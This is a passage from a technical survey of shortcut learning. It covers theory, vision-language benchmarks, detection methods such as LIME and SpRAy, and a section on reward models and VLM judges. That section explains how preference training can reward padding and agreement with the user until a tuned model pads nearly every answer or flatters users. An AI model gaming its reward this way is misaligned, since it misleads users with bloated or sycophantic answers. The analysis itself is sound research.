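Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether a classifier would still learn to use a spurious feature when there was no obvious reason to. They studied linear classifiers on tasks in which the core features determine the label, a straight boundary separates the classes and the spurious feature is only partly predictive. The classifiers still relied on the spurious feature, for two reasons.

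One reason training favours spurious features is a geometric skew. Long training moves a model that fits all its examples towards the maximum-margin boundary. For a linear classifier, this boundary is given by the weights with the smallest sum of squares that still give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. In image data, Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more examples requires larger weights. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. A minority group is small, so it contains few such cases and is easier to separate.

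For example, suppose each photograph has a shape score, positive for wolves and negative for huskies, and a snow value of +2 with snow and −2 without. The lowest shape score is 1 among the 450 wolves on snow and 5 among the 50 wolves without snow. The huskies are the reverse, so the highest shape score is −1 among the 450 huskies without snow and −5 among the 50 huskies on snow.

| | Weight for shape | Weight for snow | Sum of squares |
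|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape and snow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |

Both classifiers give every training photograph the required score, but the one that uses snow has much smaller weights, so training converges to it. A new wolf on bare ground with a shape score of 1.5 then scores 1.5/3 − 2/3 = −0.17, so it is classified as a husky. The classifier that used only shape would have classified it correctly.

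Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the size of this effect. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority groups using core features, divided by the size needed for all examples. If the spurious feature has values of +1 and −1, its weight $w$ satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If the minority is as hard to separate as the whole sample, $r$ is 1 and the upper bound is 0, so the classifier ignores the spurious feature. If $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that scored 1.

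The other reason is a statistical skew, which matters because training stops after a finite time. Suppose shape and snow each have a value of +1 or −1. Shape always matches the species, and snow matches it with probability $p$. The maximum-margin classifier ignores snow here, whatever $p$ is. But early in training every photograph has a similar loss, so the majority, in which snow matches the species, outweighs the rest and increases the weight for snow.

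With weights $a$ for shape and $b$ for snow, and a loss that falls exponentially with the score, the average loss is

$$p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}.$$

For any shape weight $a$, the best snow weight $b$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.1 if $p$ is 0.9. The snow weight stays near this value while the shape weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. Under continuous training, $a \approx \ln(0.6\,t)$ at time $t$. The ratio of the snow weight to the shape weight is 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, so training a thousand times longer only roughly halves it.

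Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that did not. They repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating examples does not change the geometry of the data, so any added reliance on the spurious feature must come from the imbalance. Networks trained on the repeated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

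They also prove that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on spurious features when neither skew is present. They do not claim this for deep networks on real tasks, where they expect the reliance to have other causes as well, and they question whether one remedy can address every cause.

### Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

A developer who knows which group each training example belongs to could give minority examples more weight, so that relying on a shortcut would no longer lower the training loss. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that this works much better in small models than in large ones.

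The researchers created 3,000 artificial examples, each with a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$ that were either +1 or −1. The two agreed in 90% of examples. Each example had 100 core features, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 100, and 100 spurious features with mean $a$ and variance 1. They trained models of different sizes, giving equal weight to the four groups defined by $y$ and $a$. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of large models levelled off at around 55%. The large models had lower average error.

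A small model cannot fit every example, so it has to find a rule that works for all four groups. A large model can reach zero training error with either kind of feature by memorizing the examples that its rule gets wrong. In high dimensions, the random noise in each example points in a nearly unique direction, so a weight in that direction corrects the prediction for that example and hardly affects any other. Each correction makes the weights larger, and training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so it favours the rule that leaves fewer examples to memorize.

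The average of the 100 core features has mean $y$ and variance 1, so a rule based on its sign is wrong for about 16% of examples, or 476 of the 3,000. The average of the spurious features predicts $a$ almost perfectly, so a rule based on it is wrong only for the 300 minority examples. By this rough count, the rule based on the spurious features requires less memorization, even though the memorized corrections are useless for new minority examples.

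Upweighting the minority doesn't change how many examples the model must memorize, and as earlier sections explained, the effect of weights fades in models that fit all their data. If we instead discard majority examples until each group has 150, for 600 in total, the spurious rule still leaves 300 to memorize, but the core rule now leaves only about 95.

The same pattern appeared on real images. Sagawa and colleagues varied the width of a neural network for CelebA and, for Waterbirds, the number of random features computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained network.

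| Worst-group error with upweighting | Best small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data | 28.5% | about 55% |
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | at least 42.4% |

Discarding examples until all groups were equally large reversed the effect of model size, so that larger models did better on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network with upweighting had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%, respectively. Standard training on all the data gave a lower average error, 4.6%.

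Undersampling can help here, despite its poor results for rare classes, because balancing the groups removes the link between the spurious feature and the label. Moving the decision threshold cannot do this, and undersampling does little else when the only problem is that a class is rare.

Under standard training without upweighting, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size, so size does not explain the shortcut itself. Upweighting failed in larger models, but using a smaller model without it did not solve the problem.

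### How far the memorization account holds

Sagawa and colleagues tested the account by changing the artificial data. A large model had the lowest worst-group error when they replaced the spurious features with uninformative noise, and also when all groups were the same size. They also varied the noise in the spurious features while keeping the core features fixed. Large models did worse than small ones only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones. In large models, a strong L2 penalty restored much of the benefit of upweighting.

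The formal proof applies only when the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data and the spurious feature has very little noise. Under these conditions, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. The simulations suggest that the effect also occurs with less extreme data.

A larger doubt about this account is that core features in photographs may not be noisy at all. People can usually tell a waterbird from a landbird, so a rule based on the bird itself should leave few exceptions to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the core feature might instead be accurate but complex, which would bring their account closer to that of Shah and colleagues. Noise and complexity may also overlap, because a network that has only partly learned to recognize birds has noisy internal evidence about them even when the photographs are clear.

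Bombari and Mondelli help explain why large models rely on spurious features without any upweighting. They prove that a very large random-features model with no penalty makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model with one. The implied penalty depends on the nonlinear function the model applies to its inputs. With a common function, the penalty was about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious features. With an almost linear function, it was about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero. In this theory, adding still more parameters does not increase the implied penalty, so reliance should level off. The proof does not cover networks that learn their own features, but small neural networks trained with almost no penalty also relied on spurious features.

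### What pretraining changes

Pretraining on other data should help if it gives a network clean, simple evidence about the core feature before the network trains on the biased sample. But pretraining can also make backgrounds easier to recognize. The large models in the Waterbirds experiment failed even though their inputs came from a pretrained network.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists results for standard training that show the same problem. On Waterbirds, pretrained image networks reached 84.1% accuracy on average but 69.1% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 95.1% and 62.6%. These figures can't show how much pretraining helped without matching results for networks that weren't pretrained.

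Park and colleagues also derive a formula that separates the two possible effects of pretraining. It applies to the embedding, the list of numbers with which a network summarizes an input before its last layer classifies it. Let $c$ be the average difference between the embeddings of different labels on the same background, multiplied by how closely the last layer aligns with that difference. Let $s$ be the same quantity for different backgrounds with the same label. In the usual case where the minority groups do worst,

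$$\text{worst-group error} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - c}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $c$ is 3 and $s$ is 1, the error is 16%. If pretraining raises $c$ to 4 and leaves $s$ unchanged, the error falls to 7%. If it also raises $s$ to 2, the error is 16% again, although the network now separates the animals better than before.

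## Shortcuts in large language, vision-language and reward models

Most of the shortcuts described so far came from data sets built for one task. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of images and texts, mostly from the web, before being adapted to a task. Whether this protects them from shortcuts depends partly on where the false correlations come from.

Varied data dilute a correlation that exists in only one source. Suppose one collector has 1,000 photographs of wolves and huskies, and the rule "snow means wolf, no snow means husky" is right for 90% of them. If someone adds 9,000 photographs from other collectors in which snow and species are unrelated, the rule is right for (900 + 4,500)/10,000 = 54% of the total, which is hardly better than guessing. But if photographers everywhere prefer wolves on snow to the same degree, the rule stays right for 90% however many photographs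 are added.

Users can also describe a task to many large models in words. When a classifier is trained on pictures of wolves in snow, the label "wolf" doesn't specify whether it refers to the animal or the snow. A user can ask a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to name the animal and ignore the background. This instruction helps only if the model can distinguish the animal from the background. Fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a pretrained model on a smaller data set, can also add correlations that the pretraining data did not have.

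### CLIP and unusual backgrounds

Early tests of these arguments used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. It has one network for images and one for text, trained together so that an image's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user compares its embedding with those of captions such as "A photo of a wolf" and "A photo of a husky" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

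*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. A modified model trained on only 12 million image-text pairs was less sensitive to the background, so a large dataset was neither sufficient nor necessary for reducing this sensitivity. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested whether CLIP could tell spiders from crabs. CLIP correctly classified about 42% of spiders on a beach, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

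CLIP can still do better than a network trained on the biased data. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large CLIP model reached 83.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without training on the task, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from standard training. The networks also differed in size and design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

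In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, the best-known test of CLIP's own shortcuts. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand and measured one CLIP model's accuracy for each animal on each background. They kept 45 animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5%. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. That model's accuracy for polar bears was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

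They then tested other CLIP models, which had to choose among 1,000 class names. The table shows some of the results.

| CLIP model | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B, filtered | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
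| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 (largest) | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Training the smaller model on about five times as much web data made almost no difference to the drop. Larger models and strictly filtered data reduced it much more.

Accuracy mostly dropped less for models trained on ImageNet than for CLIP models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. But the researchers used a CLIP model's failures to choose the backgrounds, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage, just as older tests built around the failures of ImageNet models favoured CLIP. The difference also depends on which models one compares. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 73.1% on easy photographs and 56.6% on hard ones, almost the same as VGG-11, an old ImageNet network (73.4% and 56.1%). Among more accurate models, an ImageNet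 network that matched OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 on easy photographs scored almost 5 points higher on hard ones.

CounterAnimal may also exaggerate the effect of backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues cut out the animals and placed them on plain grey, which reduced the gap for a ViT-L/14 model from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained without the original backgrounds. They used the true label to pick the right cut-out, but a method that needed no labels left a similar gap of 8.8 points. The photographs in the hard group are probably harder for other reasons too, such as smaller or partly hidden animals.

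Later benchmarks control the background more directly. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) puts each of 33 kinds of object on the same set of generated backgrounds, so that no object appears only in difficult scenes. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's photographs to study what happens after pretraining. Each animal in its training data appears on only one background (for example, one species on snow and a similar one on grass), but this pairing no longer holds in the test data.

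Wang and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning can add a shortcut. They fine-tuned CLIP on nine kinds of object, each shown against its own background colour in 80% of the training images. When the colours changed, CLIP's training method was no more robust than ordinary supervised training, even if the captions had named the background colour.

Language can also introduce new errors. *From What to How* (2025) reports more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models. Some were due to spurious visual correlations, and others to writing in the image or ambiguous names such as "crane." The models were more robust than linear classifiers to spurious correlations, but did significantly worse with ambiguous names and writing. Larger models did better, and more detailed prompts helped, especially with writing.

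### Misleading images in newer vision-language models

Newer vision-language models connect an image encoder to a large language model and can answer questions about a picture. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 624 pairs of images. The images in a pair share a multiple-choice question, but one contains a misleading cue, such as a reflection that looks like a second object, a painting of an object or a material that resembles another. The researchers made most of the normal images by editing the cue out of the misleading ones.

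The table gives accuracy on all the misleading images and, as an example, on the pairs with mirrors.

| | All misleading images | Mirrors, normal | Mirrors, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.2% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 63.8% | 85.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 86.5% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 58.2% | 91.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57.2% | 89.4% | 49.0% |
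| InternVL3 78B | 56.9% | 89.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.4% | 77.9% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 72.1% | 36.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.1% | 73.1% | 29.8% |
| Molmo 7B | 37.7% | 80.8% | 21.2% |

The other eight models scored between 39.6% and 49.2% on the misleading images. They were smaller versions of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, two SAIL-VL2 models and LLaVA-OneVision 7B. Chen and colleagues measure sensitivity as the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when the cue is present. Sensitivity was 23% for GPT-5 Chat and 1.6% for humans.

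These scores probably understate everyday accuracy, because the researchers discarded many pairs that two small models both answered correctly. The newest of the 18 models date from 2025, so the results do not show how later models perform.

A drop in accuracy on MVI-Bench can also come from weak perception rather than a spurious feature. A model may mistake a reflection for an object because it cannot distinguish them visually, not because the two appeared together in its training data. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy on misleading images rose from 46.0% to 53.9% when GPT-4.1 described the images for it, but did not improve when Qwen described them itself. This suggests that weak perception causes some of the errors.

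Longer reasoning before answering had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.1% to 63.1%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5 and slightly lowered SAIL-VL2 8B's score. The reasoning model QVQ-72B-Preview scored 6.4 points lower than Qwen2-VL 72B.

Chen and colleagues found clearer signs of spurious features in about 4% of cases, where a model was right about the misleading image but wrong about the normal one. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had to count books. In the misleading image, it missed one of two overlapping books but counted a receipt as a book, so it still gave the correct answer of two. When the researchers covered the receipt, the answer changed. The model also answered "two" for the normal image, which had only one book.

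A model can score well on ordinary benchmarks while perceiving little. *TopoPerception* (2025), by Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, tests whether models can classify generated patterns by properties such as connectedness, which cannot be judged from any small part of the image. At the easiest level, GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 12% and 33.3%, no better than guessing among the three answers that could be correct. Their success elsewhere may therefore come from local cues, but the test does not show which cues they use on photographs.

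### Unlearning objects that are not there

A more direct test for object–background shortcuts is to ask a model whether an object is present in an image that shows only its usual surroundings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts photographs into four groups by whether they contain the object and whether they contain things that often accompany it. Worst-group accuracy then reveals both missed objects and false detections.

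The paper also tries to remove the shortcut by fine-tuning a model to keep answering "yes" when an object appears without its usual surroundings and to give "yes" a lower probability when the surroundings appear without the object.

| | Overall, before | Worst group, before | Overall, after | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 54.4% | 32.0% | 77.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.7% | 46.3% | 82.9% | 62.8% |
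| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.8% | 47.5% | 77.2% | 59.2% |

Before the correction, all three models were right less than half the time on their worst group. In a related test where the object was absent but its surroundings were visible, the uncorrected model reported the object in 56% to 65% of cases, and the corrected model did so in 12% to 23%.

The held-out photographs in the table were constructed in the same way as the training photographs, which favours the correction. The gains varied more across models on MM-SpuBench, a separate benchmark of spurious correlations. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 88.7% for Qwen3-VL but only from 60.1% to 64.3% for Qwen3.5. The paper gives two different corrected figures for LLaVA, 71.9% and 78.3%, up from 59.7%.

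Removing the background is another possible correction. When Rubinstein and colleagues cut out the bird in Waterbirds images using the true label, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0%. Without the label, accuracy reached only 86.8%, because the method sometimes selected the wrong part of the image. On the ImageNet-9 benchmark, cutting out objects without labels lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%.

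### How a reward model learns a shortcut

Fine-tuning on human preferences can introduce shortcuts of a different kind. Annotators compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict which one they choose. It gives each answer a score $r$, and training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

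The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If both answers have the same score, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points more, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. A reward model is therefore a classifier of pairs with the usual cross-entropy loss.

Suppose, as an invented example, that annotators choose the longer answer in 70% of comparisons. A reward model that used only length would minimize its loss by scoring the longer answer $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher. Longer answers may be better because they contain more useful information, but this model would also reward padding. A model with imperfect evidence about usefulness can lower its loss by giving length some weight, for the same reason that snow helped a model that already used shape.

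Later optimization can turn this modest preference into a rule. Developers use the reward model to train a language model, often by maximizing the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\pi_0(y)$ the original probability of answer $y$, the best new probabilities are

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a short answer and a padded version of it, and the reward model scores the padded one 0.85 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model pads 70% of its answers, which is also how often the annotators chose the padded version. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of padding are $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, so the model pads almost every answer. If the score also keeps rising with length, training can favour answers longer than any the annotators compared.

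Headings, bullet points and agreement with the user can become shortcuts in the same way. Suppose users state an opinion with their question and are right 80% of the time, and annotators always choose the correct answer. A reward model that always prefers agreement predicts 80% of the annotators' choices, but it is wrong whenever the user is mistaken, which is when a correct answer is most useful.

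One possible correction is to balance the comparisons by giving a weight of 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 to each one that the shorter answer won. Length alone then no longer predicts the choice. But if longer answers won because they were more complete, the reward model will undervalue them unless it recognizes completeness in some other way. The weights may also lose their effect if the model trains until it fits every comparison.

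### Reward models and judges that neglect the image

A multimodal reward model scores answers to questions about images, but the text of the answers alone may be enough to predict many human choices. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), by Li and colleagues, tests this by removing the images from training or testing. Text-only shortcuts gave high accuracy on data from the same source as the training data, but generalized poorly to other data. A reward model could pass an ordinary held-out test even if its scores don't depend on whether an answer matches the image. Li and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to training examples that require the image.

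Developers also prompt general models to act as judges without training them on preferences. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) cites studies which found that language-model judges favored longer answers and answers in certain positions, and were less accurate when an answer contained invented citations. The paper then measures how often vision-language judges agreed with human choices on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, with and without the image.

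| Judge | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 56.2% | 53.3% |

No judge's accuracy rose by as much as 3 points when the image was included, and two judges were slightly more accurate without it. On a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, including the image raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points.

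Zou and colleagues trace this to a preference for informative answers, those with more explanation, facts or context. They had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. To measure a judge's informativeness bias, they subtracted its accuracy on pairs where humans chose the less informative answer from its accuracy on the other pairs. The bias was 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

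Humans chose the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66.5% and its bias was 59 points, so it was right on about 85% of the pairs where humans preferred the more informative answer and about 26% of the others. If both kinds of pair were equally common, its accuracy would be about 56%. When Zou and colleagues balanced the data this way, the judges' accuracy was about 55%.

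Difficulty alone doesn't explain the 26% accuracy on pairs in which the less informative answer is better, because it would only bring accuracy down to about 50%. These pairs could still be harder, since the judge must notice an error in the more detailed answer. In some cases, a judge chose the wrong answer even though it answered the question correctly when asked directly. The instructions may contribute to this, because common judging prompts ask for depth and detail as well as accuracy.

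Length explains only part of the bias. When the researchers made the answers equally long, the bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama 3.2 Vision, from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6 34B. The result shows that informativeness matters apart from length, but it doesn't establish Zou and colleagues' conclusion that informativeness is the root cause of length bias.

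Their correction, BIRCH, has the judge first rewrite the candidate answers to remove claims that the image does not support, and then compare each answer with the rewritten version. Because this version is as detailed as the candidates, the judge can check their details against it without penalizing detail itself. Across eight judges and two benchmarks, BIRCH reduced informativeness bias by up to 17% and raised performance by up to 9.8%. Even a reduction of 17 points would leave GPT-4o with a bias of 42. The method also depends on how accurately the judge interprets the image, since any error it fails to detect will stay in the rewritten answer.

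## Finding out that a model relies on a spurious feature

Counting how many wolves in the data stand on snow can reveal a spurious correlation, but an investigator has to test the model to find out whether it uses that correlation. The choice of test depends mainly on whether the investigator already suspects a particular feature.

### Accuracy by group

An investigator who suspects that a model relies on a spurious feature can record the feature's value for every held-out example, group the examples by that value, and measure accuracy in each group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on small image sets with known spurious features. They made two versions of most sets, one in which a rule that used only the spurious feature would be right for 98% of images and one in which it would be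 right for 74%.

| Task (spurious feature) | Feature alone is right | Validation accuracy | Test, mean of four groups | Test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 98% | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| | 74% | 92.0% | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Smiling (opacity of a watermark) | 98% | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| | 74% | 77.5% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 98% | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
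| | 74% | 89.0% | 76.2% | 40.6% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 98% | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| | 74% | 88.5% | 75.4% | 42.1% |

In all four pairs, the network with the higher validation accuracy had the lower mean accuracy across groups. As with the chest X-rays from two hospitals, a stronger link between feature and label raised the score on data from the same source.

This method needs enough examples in each group. Each validation set had 200 images, with only two in each minority group. A network that is right half the time on a two-image group has a 25% chance of scoring 0% and a 25% chance of scoring 100%. Training images can't be used instead, because seven of the study's nine networks classified every group of their training images perfectly.

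### Whether ordinary test accuracy is enough

Testing a model at another site, as Zech and colleagues did with chest X-rays, requires new labelled cases but no record of the spurious feature. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models' accuracy on the original source correlated strongly with their accuracy on a new one, which is a reason to think that ordinary test accuracy is often a good guide. The correlation held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose, and across model designs, training set sizes and training durations.

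Accuracy can still fall while the ranking of the models barely changes, as with the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on the original source and 60%, 67% and 74% at a new site. These scores lie on a straight line, so a fourth model that scores 95% on the original source should score 81% at the new site. If it scored only 65%, it would probably be relying on something the others did not. But all four models could lie on the line if they relied on the same shortcut to a similar degree.

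Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals that Delzer and Bender used. The hospitals' images have different colour casts, which may contribute to the weaker correlation for Camelyon17.

Ordinary accuracy is least useful for choosing between models that differ in how much they rely on a shortcut. The accuracy ranking of the two newsgroup classifiers, for example, reversed when they were tested on web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues also created such cases deliberately by adding ten meaningless features to product reviews. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They searched for pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most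 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. They found such pairs, but because they selected them for this difference, the experiment does not show how often validation accuracy misleads.

### Changing only the suspected feature

A more direct test is to change only the suspected feature, such as the source tags on horse photographs or the left-right markers on chest X-rays described earlier, and see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this test into a score. They take inputs that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the class linked with it. They then add the feature and measure the share of inputs that the model now assigns to that class. Suppose a hospital tag goes with X-rays of young children. If adding the tag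 to 200 X-rays of older patients makes the model classify 180 of them as young children, the score is 0.9. The researchers treat a score above 0.85 as reliance on the feature and require a score below 0.1 to rule it out.

Investigators can test a tag by pasting it onto an image, but they can't do the same with a patient's sex or age on an X-ray. Counterfactual explainers use a generative model to look for a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's decision, so the investigator doesn't have to name a feature in advance. Delzer and Bender show two results for faces that a classifier had labelled "not smiling." In one, the explainer changed the mouth into a smile. In the other, it left the mouth alone and made the image's watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark as a shortcut.

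The change has to be realistic because faint, noise-like patterns that are meaningless to a person can also reverse a network's decision. Delzer and Bender's explainer therefore makes its changes with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The explainer can also produce several counterfactuals for one image, each with a different change. An expert then judges which counterfactuals really change the class, and their share indicates how much the classifier relies on core features. If the diffusion model learns from the same biased images that smiles and opaque watermarks go together, it may change both at once.

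### LIME

An investigator who has no feature in mind can use an explanation method to find a candidate. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used on a classifier of wolves and huskies, approximates a classifier's behaviour around one input with a much simpler model.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Create variants of the input by removing random parts, for example by greying out patches.
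3. Run the classifier on each variant and record the probability of the class of interest.
4. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the parts present, using at most $K$ parts.

The weights of the linear model are the explanation. Let $x$ be the input, $f$ the classifier, $z$ a variant and $z'$ a list of ones and zeros that records which parts $z$ contains. LIME looks for the model $g$, from a set $G$ of simple models, that minimizes

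$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

$D$ measures distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. Here $\Omega$ is infinite for a model with more than $K$ nonzero weights and zero otherwise. Finding the best $K$ parts would take too long, so LIME selects $K$ parts with the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

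Suppose a photograph has two parts, an animal and a snowy background. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.95 for the whole photograph, 0.85 for the snow alone, 0.10 for the animal alone and 0 for a grey image. Weights of 0.85 for the snow and 0.10 for the animal fit all four results exactly, so the classifier relies mainly on the snow for this photograph.

The linear model can also mislead. Suppose either part alone is enough for the classifier, so the probability is 1 for every variant except the grey image. If all variants count equally, the best linear model without a constant term gives each part a weight of 0.67. It predicts an impossible probability of 1.33 for the whole photograph, and it wrongly implies that removing one part would lower the probability. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest checking how well the linear model fits the variants. They also note that patches cannot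 explain a classifier that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone.

The researchers tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that they had trained to use at most ten words per review, so they knew which words the models used. LIME found over 90% of those words. To help a user judge a whole model, they chose a few inputs whose explanations together covered as many important features as possible, counting a feature as important if it had large weights in many explanations.

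### SpRAy

Someone who reads explanations one at a time can miss a rare cue. If a tag appears in 1% of images, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no tag. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups the heatmaps of a whole data set so that a person can inspect the groups. This method revealed the four strategies for recognizing horses.

The heatmaps usually come from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the network's output score and passes it back through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the original score. SpRAy then measures the similarity of two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for example with

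$$s_{ij}=e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

and sets the similarity to zero unless the two are near neighbours. These values form a matrix $S$. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the eigenvectors of $I-D^{-1}S$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, which a standard algorithm can cluster.

Suppose two heatmaps highlight a tag and two highlight a horse, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. The vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are then eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0. The first two heatmaps get the coordinates (1, 0) and the other two get (0, 1), which separates the two strategies perfectly.

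Spurious features are harder to recover from real data. Delzer and Bender tried to recover the known spurious features in nine data sets and got usable labels for five: both sets of squares, one of the two smiling sets (their text and tables disagree on which), one of the two tissue sets and a set of ovarian follicles. They failed on both hair-colour sets. Usable labels could still be inaccurate. In one smiling set, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in a minority group, but only 20% of them belonged there.

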